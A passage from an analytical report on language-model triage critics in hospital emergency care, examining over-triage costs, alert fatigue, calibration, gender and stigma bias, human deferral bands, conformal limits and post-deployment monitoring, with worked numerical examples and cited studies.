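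Their model also assumes that workload grows in proportion to the number of errors. In the queue example, this is reasonable only when the urgent stream has plenty of spare capacity. At the upper end of both ranges, AI triage adds about 16 escalations per 1,000 patients. If the urgent stream starts at 54% of capacity, these raise the mean wait only from 1.2 to 1.5 treatment times. If it starts at 90%, they raise the wait from 9 to 26. Counting the same harm for every false alarm would therefore be roughly right for the first hospital but badly wrong for the second.

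There is less evidence from primary care. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) found only four prospective studies with real patients, all of tools that followed fixed rules or decision trees. Over-triage ranged from 8 to 29% and under-triage from 2 to 17.2%, but the studies used different definitions of both errors. The Finnish tool with the highest over-triage rate also had the highest under-triage rate, so a high over-triage rate does not show that a system is safe. No study systematically assessed adverse events.

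Over-triage by an app adds to a hospital's load only if the patient acts on it. In a Dutch study in the review, 60% of over-triaged users intended to follow the app's advice, though the comparison with nurses included only ten such users. In a US study, 53% of the people the tool classified as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. If software inside a hospital applies a critic's escalations automatically, patients cannot disregard them in this way, so a false-alarm rate that was manageable in an app may be too high in a triage queue.

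### When staff stop responding

A false alarm can also reduce the value of later, correct alarms. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* reports interviews with people who govern hospital alerts and clinicians who receive them. The governance staff worried most about a needed alert failing to appear, and considered too few alerts riskier than too many. The clinicians had lost trust in the alerts and overrode most of them, whether or not they were appropriate. The hospital had in effect chosen a high cost ratio without accounting for how its staff would react.

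Studies of other alerts support the same conclusion. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports a median override rate of 87% for warnings about drug interactions. It also describes a hospital where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review found that 92% of these alerts were clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it with 75% fewer alerts. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, 30 of 48 studies of alerting reported mainly negative effects, and some staff had deliberately switched alarms off.

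*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that a nurse may have good reason to override an alert, such as when it is a duplicate or the patient is a known exception. Evidence that alert volume itself causes inattention is weaker. According to *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. But the study was cross-sectional and relied partly on self-reports, and busier wards may produce both more alerts and more tired nurses.

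Even a small loss of attention could cancel the critic's benefit. Before the critic's review, 40 of the 135 escalations (30%) are emergencies. After it, 46 of about 227 (20%) are. Suppose staff at first respond promptly to every escalation and cannot tell which ones the critic added. If they then respond promptly to fewer than 87% of escalations, chosen without regard to need, fewer than 40 emergencies get prompt care, and the loop does worse than the generator alone.

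Labelling the critic's escalations separately would protect staff's trust in the generator's escalations, but staff might soon ignore the critic's because fewer than 7% of them are emergencies. If a second model rejects most of the critic's wrong objections, that share rises to about 17%. Before launching the critic, a hospital can record how quickly staff respond to escalations and why they override them, then check whether responses to true emergencies slow after launch.

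In home monitoring, a fixed cost ratio can favour a system that sends a very large number of alerts. *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed thresholds with Sentinel, an AI agent that reviews patients' blood pressure, oxygen and weight readings from home and looks up their medical records. The comparison used 467 readings, 104 of which a majority of three clinicians had judged to need action within 24 hours.

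| | Readings needing action caught, of 104 | False alarms, of 363 |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 92 | 52 |
| Fixed thresholds | 102 | 148 |

The fixed thresholds add 9.6 false alarms for each extra reading caught. At a cost ratio of 10, they are slightly better in theory, but staff would face 250 alerts instead of 144. If the extra alerts led staff to overlook about one in ten of the alerts that mattered, the advantage would disappear. Kim and colleagues partly blame excessive alerts for the failure of earlier heart failure monitoring trials. In one trial, the average patient generated 35 alerts in six months. The explanation is plausible, but those trials did not compare different volumes of alerts.

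### A deployment that improved patient flow

Triage can improve without slowing a department down. Taylor and colleagues studied a triage support tool at three US emergency departments and reported that it improved both patient flow and the identification of critically ill patients. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes the tool and its economic effects, using 170,723 visits from the 180 days before and after the tool's introduction at each site.

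The tool estimates three risks: intensive care or death in hospital, emergency surgery, and admission. If either of the first two passes a set threshold, it recommends level 1 or 2. The risk of admission guides the choice among levels 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommendation with an explanation and makes the decision.

| Level assigned | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 27.3% | 24.9% |
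| 3 | 48.8% | 39.7% |
| 4 or 5 | 23.9% | 35.4% |

Median length of stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. After adjusting for other factors, the researchers attributed about 16 minutes of that reduction to the tool. The departments also handled 9.6% more visits.

Much of the shift came from moving patients out of level 3 and into fast-track areas that treat minor problems without a bed. A critic that can only escalate patients could not make this change. The share of patients at levels 1 and 2 also fell slightly, so the department did not find more critically ill patients simply by escalating more people. This fits the argument for distinguishing more accurately between urgent and less urgent patients rather than lowering the threshold for escalation.

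The study has no control group, and the three departments introduced the tool between 2021 and 2023, when other changes after the pandemic may also have affected patient flow. Several of the researchers, including Levin, work for the vendor. The results show that caution and good flow can coexist, but they do not predict what a language-model critic would do, because the tool is a trained classifier that advises nurses.

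### Whether recorded over-triage is always an error

If the reference level is too low, a correct escalation counts as over-triage. Kim and colleagues examined this possibility for Sentinel, which rated 105 of the 467 readings as more urgent than the clinicians' majority did. In 17 of these, the gap was at least two levels on a four-level scale from "not an issue" to "emergency". Two physicians independently regraded these 17 cases.

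| Physician's new grade | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|
| At least as urgent as Sentinel's ("justified") | 7 | 11 |
| Between the majority's and Sentinel's ("debatable") | 8 | 5 |
| Same as the majority's ("true overtriage") | 2 | 1 |

Kim and colleagues combine the first two rows and report that the physicians upheld the escalation in 88% and 94% of cases. But in a debatable case, the physician still considered Sentinel's level too high. The physicians fully agreed with Sentinel's level or chose a higher one in 41% and 65% of cases. After discussion, they agreed that 11 cases were justified and 6 were debatable.

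The design also favoured the agent. The physicians could see the original grades and the agent's reasoning, so they knew which cases were in dispute and had read an argument for escalation. Most of the paper's authors work for the company that developed Sentinel. Grades in this field vary widely, and any two of the original clinicians agreed on only about 60% of readings. If researchers select cases where the majority's grade was unusually low compared with the agent's, new graders will tend to choose higher grades by chance alone. Nobody checked what later happened to the patients.

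The results are still evidence against treating the majority's grade as the truth. The majority graded 9 of the 17 cases "not an issue", and neither physician chose that grade for any of them. We can conclude little from these results about the other 88 over-triaged readings, where the gap was one step and no physician reviewed the grade.

A hospital can run a fairer version of this test on its critic. Clinicians would grade a mixture of cases that the critic escalated and cases it left alone, without seeing the triage level either model assigned or its reasoning. The share of escalations they consider unwarranted would measure the critic's judgement. But to estimate waiting times, the hospital has to count every escalation, because a patient whose escalation was justified occupies a bed for just as long as one whose escalation wasn't.

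## Checking calibration, patient groups and uncertain cases

A cautious critic may estimate each patient's risk accurately and escalate at a low threshold, or it may overstate the risk. Both produce more escalations, so a hospital cannot tell them apart by counting escalations alone. The difference matters once a nurse reads the stated risk or software applies a threshold to it.

### Counting the skew twice

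An overstated risk multiplies whatever cost ratio the hospital applies. Suppose the critic multiplies the odds of an emergency by k, and the system escalates at an agreed ratio r, which means at stated odds above 1/r. The condition for escalating is then

k × true odds > 1 / r, or true odds > 1 / (k × r)

and the system acts on a ratio of k × r. This is how a tenfold inflation and an agreed ratio of 10 combined into a ratio of 100 in the earlier example of a generator that overstated risk.

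Suppose a critic triages all 1,000 patients in the illustrative cohort and separates emergencies from other cases as well as the bell-curve generator does. Applying the ratio of 10 once catches about 39 of the 50 emergencies, with 82 false alarms. Applying it twice catches about 48, with 370 false alarms, which is about 30 more false alarms for each extra emergency caught.

A designer can easily make this mistake by telling the critic to be cautious in the same prompt that asks for a probability, or by training it with unequal penalties. The designer won't see the problem in the ROC curve or in the cost ratio recovered from the critic's own probabilities, because neither depends on whether the stated risks match the true ones.

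### Reliability tables and recalibration

A reliability table compares stated risks with actual outcomes. In this invented example, a critic that inflates the odds of an emergency tenfold has reviewed 10,000 patients whom a generator left in the queue, and clinicians have since determined which of them were emergencies.

| Stated risk | Patients | Average stated risk | Emergencies implied | Actual emergencies | Actual share |
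|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 5,000 | 1% | 50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 2 to 9% | 3,000 | 5% | 150 | 16 | 0.5% |
| 9 to 30% | 1,400 | 20% | 280 | 34 | 2.4% |
| 30 to 50% | 480 | 40% | 192 | 30 | 6.3% |
| Over 50% | 120 | 80% | 96 | 34 | 28% |

If the critic had accurate probabilities and a low threshold, the implied and actual numbers would match, however many patients it escalated. Here, with a threshold of about 9%, the critic escalates the last three rows, which contain 2,000 patients, 98 of them emergencies. A stated risk of 50% corresponds to an actual risk of 9.1%, so at a ratio of 10 the critic should escalate only the last row. The other 1,880 patients include 64 emergencies, so escalating them produces about 28 false alarms for each emergency caught.

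The hospital can correct the probabilities by fitting a line to its reviewed cases:

corrected log odds = a + b × stated log odds

This method is called Platt scaling. For the critic in the table, b is 1 and a is −2.3, the natural logarithm of one tenth. A simpler method, temperature scaling, only divides the log odds by a constant. *Osler* (2026), which presents a set of medical decision models, reports that temperature scaling on development data sharply reduced calibration error on unseen clinical tasks. But temperature scaling leaves a stated risk of 50% at 50%, so it cannot undo a skew in one direction.

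Many papers replace the table with a single number, the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. A model can score well on it without distinguishing between patients at all. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a model that returns probabilities over a fixed list of actions, and four general language models on 135 decisions about what care to recommend. The models' calibration errors ranged from 0.133 to 0.317. A forecast that gave every patient the same probabilities had an error of 0.009, because those probabilities matched the overall frequencies.

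*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes a more dangerous case, in which a small model called Laya-421M had a calibration error of only 0.025 on a triage question but answered no for 85% of the vignettes and missed two thirds of the level 1 emergencies. Five other configurations scored exactly 66.7% when asked whether the patient needed "immediate care". They apparently included urgent patients at levels 2 and 3, while the answer key counted only level 1. Recalibrating a critic on labels for a different question would build that mismatch into its probabilities.

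A fit can also fail on new patients. You et al. chose two thresholds to keep unnecessary requests for more information at or below 10%, but on new cases the rates were 15% and 16%. A change in the patient mix can also make a fit inaccurate. If emergencies rise from 5% to 10% of arrivals and look the same as before, a patient whose signs used to imply a 5% risk now has a 10% risk. The hospital therefore needs a new fit after any change of model, prompt or patient mix.

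Published studies give little help with checking calibration. Yamin and colleagues found most of their configurations poorly calibrated, and Ashour and colleagues list weak reporting of calibration among the main defects of triage prediction studies. Qiang and colleagues do report a calibration error of 0.021 for CRS-Triage, a system meant for selective prediction.

### Relabelling cautious chatbots

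A model that assigns levels instead of probabilities can have misplaced thresholds too. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* used 112 vignettes, 28 at each of four levels: routine care (A), assessment within a week (B), assessment within 24 to 48 hours (C) and immediate assessment (D). The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. In 763 of their 786 errors across all levels, they chose a level that was too urgent.

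Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to rate cases as more urgent (rank correlation −0.73). GPT-5.4 missed none of its 28 emergencies but rated cases 0.65 levels too urgent on average. Qwen3-235B missed eight and rated cases 0.37 levels too urgent on average.

Despite these differences, the chatbots ranked the vignettes in much the same order. Their rank agreement with the intended levels varied only from 0.79 to 0.87, while their exact accuracy varied from 42% to 72%. The researchers concluded that the chatbots differed mainly in where they set the cutoffs between levels.

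They then fitted a translation rule for each chatbot. A rule might convert the chatbot's C to a B, but it could never reverse the order of two levels. They fitted the rules using each chatbot's answers to patient messages that Claude Opus 4.6 had written from the vignettes, then applied them unchanged to its answers to messages that GPT-5.4 had written. Across the 13 chatbots still available, mean accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and none lost sensitivity to emergencies.

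However, both sets of messages described the same 112 cases. The rules had already been fitted to the right answer for every test case, so the result shows that they still work when the wording changes, but not whether they work on new patients. The intended levels are also disputable. Clinicians clearly agreed on the level of 11 vignettes written as level B, and they chose C for five of them. A rule fitted to the intended levels may therefore delay some patients whom clinicians would see sooner.

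A hospital could fit such a rule to its own critic on one group of patients and test it on another. Under an escalation-only rule, the system should translate the critic's level before comparing it with the generator's draft. Otherwise it will act on every C that should have been translated to B.

### One skew, uneven errors

A low overall miss rate can hide a cluster of misses in one type of case. Of the 23 missed psychiatric emergencies, 17 came from vignettes about a general deterioration in the patient's mental state. Seven of the 15 chatbots under-triaged a patient with severe panic disorder who had eaten too little for five days and could not stay safe alone. They gave weight to the absence of a suicidal plan.

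Misses can also cluster at one level. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) evaluated patient-facing triage tools on 10,030 cases. In one tool, 58.9% of under-triaged patients were level 1 patients placed at level 2. In another, 65.2% were level 2 patients placed at level 3. A critic that only moves patients between levels 2 and 3 would help many of the second tool's under-triaged patients but few of the first's.

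In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested whether five language models triage women and men differently. They built 9,346 pairs of vignettes from real emergency records, with a different patient gender and first name in each version, and asked the models for ESI levels. GPT-4.1-Nano gave the two versions different levels in 9.9% of pairs and Nemotron-3-Super in 43.8%, with the other models in between. Chance explains little of this, at least for Gemini-3-Flash, which changed its answer only about 0.4% of the time when it was given the same case twice.

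The direction varied by model. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the female version the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the male version, and Gemini did so 1.34 times as often. Nemotron's many changes nearly balanced out, but the male version got the less urgent level slightly more often.

DeepSeek nevertheless looked fair on calibration, with a gap of only 0.013 between women and men when Young and Matthews compared its levels with hospital admissions. Calibration measures whether women at level 3 are admitted as often as men at level 3, while the swap checks whether the same patient gets the same level. If doctors admit women less often than men with the same signs, a model that rates those women as less urgent can pass the calibration test and fail the swap test.

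Removing the name, age and gender cut Gemini's changes from 11.7% to 0.5% and eliminated DeepSeek's bias against women. But age is a real risk factor in triage, and when Young and Matthews left it in, DeepSeek's ratio was still 1.25. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced agreement with the recorded levels for all five and made four change their answers more often.

Labels in the record can also lower a patient's priority. Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center paired emergency patients who had looked similarly ill on arrival and asked three language models which to treat first. Only one patient in each pair had later deteriorated. According to UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026), all three models picked the higher-risk patient much more often than chance before the researchers added any potentially stigmatising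 detail.

Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports the effects of adding one detail to that patient's record. A history of frequent emergency visits made the models switch to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, and a history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. The harmful effect was 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points larger when the same history was described in stigmatising rather than neutral words. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect. The models compared pairs of patients instead of ranking everyone in a waiting room, and the results varied widely between models.

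*AI assisted rheumatology triage changes referral framing* found that wording had a similar effect on specialist referrals, where a dismissive note from the referring clinician mainly lowered the urgency that models assigned. The generator's draft could affect a critic in the same way. If the draft calls the man on warfarin a frequent attender with a trivial cut, the critic may treat his case as minor too.

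A model that tends to recommend more care can still be inconsistent. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, compared five language models with physicians and found that most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did. They then changed the patient's gender or the tone of the description. Where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same, these changes lowered accuracy by 13 and 14 points for two models and by 1 to 4 points for the other three.

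### Whether a biased critic narrows the gap

None of these studies tested a critic, so they don't show whether a skew towards escalation narrows or widens the gaps between groups. It could do either. Suppose a generator catches 85% of emergencies in group A and 75% in group B. An escalation-only critic that finds 60% of the misses in both groups raises these figures to 94% and 90%, which shrinks the gap from 10 percentage points to 4. But an emergency patient in group B is still 1.67 times as likely to be missed as one in group A, as before.

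If the critic shares the generator's blind spot, it may find only 30% of the misses in group B. Sensitivity then improves in both groups, reaching 82.5% in group B, but the gap between them widens to 11.5 percentage points. In this example, the gap narrows only if the critic finds more than 36% of group B's misses.

Raising the cost ratio for everyone is a poor remedy for a bias that affects one group. If the critic halves the odds of an emergency for that group, an agreed ratio of 10 is effectively 5 for them. Doubling the ratio restores 10 for that group but raises it to 20 for everyone else. Correcting the group's probabilities, or removing the detail that distorts them, addresses the cause.

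Measurement is slow for small groups. A group that makes up a tenth of the illustrative cohort would have five emergencies per 1,000 arrivals, and the generator would miss about one of them, so collecting 50 misses would take about 50,000 arrivals. Changing the patient's group within the same record avoids that wait, because every reviewed emergency can be used to test every group. This shows whether the critic's answer changes, but determining which answer was right requires an outcome or a clinician's label.

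### Deferral as a third choice

When neither automatic decision is clearly better, the system can send the case to a person. Let H be the cost of one human review, in the same units as the error costs, and suppose at first that the reviewer is always right. Review is the cheapest choice when H is lower than the expected costs of both waiting, p × C_FN, and escalating, (1 − p) × C_FP, which gives the band

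H / C_FN < p < 1 − H / C_FP

If a miss costs 10, an unnecessary escalation 1 and a human review 0.2, a person should review patients whose risk is between 2% and 80%. If a review costs 0.5, the range narrows to between 5% and 50%. At a review cost of about 0.91, the range shrinks to the ordinary escalation threshold of 9.1%, and review is no longer worthwhile.

Real reviewers make mistakes. If they miss a share m of emergencies and wrongly escalate a share f of other patients, the band becomes

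(H + f × C_FP) / [(1 − m) × C_FN + f × C_FP] < p < [(1 − f) × C_FP − H] / [(1 − f) × C_FP + m × C_FN]

With H at 0.2 and both error rates at 10%, the band runs from 3.3% to 37%. If the reviewers were only as accurate as the Californian nurses, who missed about 34% of critically ill patients and had a false-alarm rate of about 17%, the band would run from 5.5% to 15%. Above 15%, immediate escalation would then be better than a review that might return an emergency to the queue. The formula uses the same reviewer error rates at every level of risk, and H has to include any harm from waiting for the review.

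Many systems instead defer the answers in which the model has least confidence. A model that puts a patient's risk at 5% is 95% confident that the patient can wait, so such a system would decide the case itself, even though a nurse should review it at a review cost of 0.2.

Recent studies show how much a confidence rule can automate. *Osler* covers clinical documents and hospital records. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) tests the Decision2Care system on about 546 clinical cases. *Beveridge* (2026) covers general decisions outside triage.

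| Model and material | Share decided without a person | Accuracy of those decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Osler-9B, clinical documents | 80% | 98.2% |
| Osler-9B, hospital records | 80% | 82.8% |
| Osler-9B, hospital records | 50% | 90.3% |
| Decision2Care, clinical cases | 49% | 98.5% |
| Decision2Care, clinical cases | 70% | 95.0% |
| Beveridge-Large-C, general decisions | 76% | at least 95% |
| Jev, general decisions | 59% | at least 95% |

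A 5% limit on the overall error rate is almost useless in triage. In the illustrative cohort, 95% of patients are not emergencies, so a program that leaves everyone in the queue meets the limit without finding any emergencies. A hospital instead has to limit the share of emergencies that the system leaves without review.

Deferral also depends on well-calibrated probabilities. *ConfTriage* (2026), a study of lung nodules, proves an upper bound, set by calibration error, on how much worse its deferral rule can be than the best rule of the same kind. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026), almost no decisions could be automated at 95% accuracy using a language model's raw probabilities, but 42% could be automated using a calibrated score.

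Leaving the choice to the model is risky because models tend to decide too early. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) let models assign a triage level or wait for more of the conversation. Most models chose a level a quarter or half of the way through, earlier than expert clinicians did. In You and colleagues' test, 37 of the 135 decisions called for more information, and Jev recognised only three of them. When asked separately whether the information was sufficient, Jev recognised 36 of the 37, but it also asked for more in 54 of the other 98.

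Other warning signs are only partly reliable. In *ELICITED* (2026), GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they placed a level 1 or 2 patient at level 4 or 5, but other models did not. *Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether agreement between two models could justify skipping human review. Agreement was reliable for self-care but not for cases needing urgent review.

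### Limiting missed emergencies with conformal methods

Conformal prediction can limit missed emergencies even if the critic's scores are poorly calibrated. Suppose a hospital wants to leave at most 5% of emergencies in the queue without review. It finds the tenth-lowest of the critic's risk scores for 199 past emergencies. The system then releases a patient to the ordinary queue only if the patient's score is below that value. If new emergencies resemble the old ones, a new emergency's score is equally likely to take any of 200 places in the ranking, so its chance of falling below the tenth-lowest score is at most 10 in 200, or 5%.

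Applying the same procedure to past non-emergencies gives a second score, above which the system escalates automatically. A person reviews every patient who falls between the two scores. Limiting missed emergencies to 1% requires at least 99 past emergencies, and with fewer the system cannot release anyone.

The middle group may be very large. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (2026) came close to its target of including the true outcome in 90% of predictions. But 72.7% of the predictions included both outcomes, which left those cases undecided. A triage system with that result would pass most of its cases to the nurses.

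The guarantee weakens when the mix of patients changes. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) focuses on patients whom a system releases without immediate review. Suppose a system releases 5% of emergencies, the most its limit allows, and 70% of other patients. If emergencies rise from 5% to 10% of arrivals, the limit can still hold, but the share of emergencies among released patients doubles from about 0.4% to 0.8%. The limit is also an average across patient groups, so it can hold overall while the system releases 15% of emergencies in a group that accounts for a tenth of all emergencies. The hospital therefore has to check each group separately.

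### Monitoring after release

Once the critic is in use, the hospital learns far more about the patients the critic escalates than about the others, because escalated patients get tests that reveal emergencies, while a patient whose emergency the critic missed may go home without a diagnosis. If the hospital counts only the emergencies that staff happen to discover, the critic's sensitivity will look higher than it is.

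For every patient, including those whose drafts the critic approved, the hospital should log:

- the record as the models received it, with missing values marked as missing
- the generator's draft, the critic's probability and objection, and the final level
- the model versions, prompts, reasoning settings, threshold and cost ratio in force
- any deferral or override, with the reason and the time of each step
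- the eventual outcome, and the patient characteristics needed for separate reliability tables

Several events should trigger a review:

- **A change to the system.** Before a new model, prompt, answer format or record system goes live, staff rerun a fixed set of reviewed cases. They also rerun it weekly, because a supplier may update a hosted model without notice.
- **An unusual escalation rate.** With 200 arrivals a day like those in the illustrative cohort, the critic would escalate about 128 patients a week. A count below 96 or above 160 would rarely happen by chance.
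- **A change in the patients.** A flu season or the closure of a nearby clinic can make the last calibration fit obsolete.
- **A drift in calibration or a gap between groups.** The hospital sets the tolerated size before release, so that nobody has to argue about it afterwards.
- **A serious missed emergency.** Clinicians examine the case at once, whatever the averages look like.

The hospital also needs a fallback for a failed review. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) proposes one for diagnostic systems. The hospital sets its limits before release, and if the system can't pass certification, clinicians review every case until it is recalibrated and recertified. With a triage critic, the hospital would return to nurse triage.

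To find patients whom nobody escalated, staff can search for later events: a move to a more urgent level while waiting, an unplanned return within a few days, an intensive care admission or a death. Records from neighbouring hospitals and death registers help trace patients who went elsewhere. Clinicians then judge whether the danger was recognisable from the information the critic had at the time.

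Outcome searches overlook patients who were in danger but recovered, so clinicians should also review a random sample of those left in the queue. In the illustrative cohort, about 774 patients remain in the queue after the critic's review, and 4 of them are emergencies. A random sample of 200 would miss all 4 about a third of the time. Even if the sample contained no emergencies, the miss rate could still be 1.5%, or about 12 patients in 774.

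Sampling by risk makes the search for misses more efficient. Clinicians might review everyone just below the threshold and a 5% sample of the patients with the lowest stated risks, counting each miss in the sample as 20. They still need the sample because a patient whose warfarin use nobody recorded will probably be in the low-risk group.
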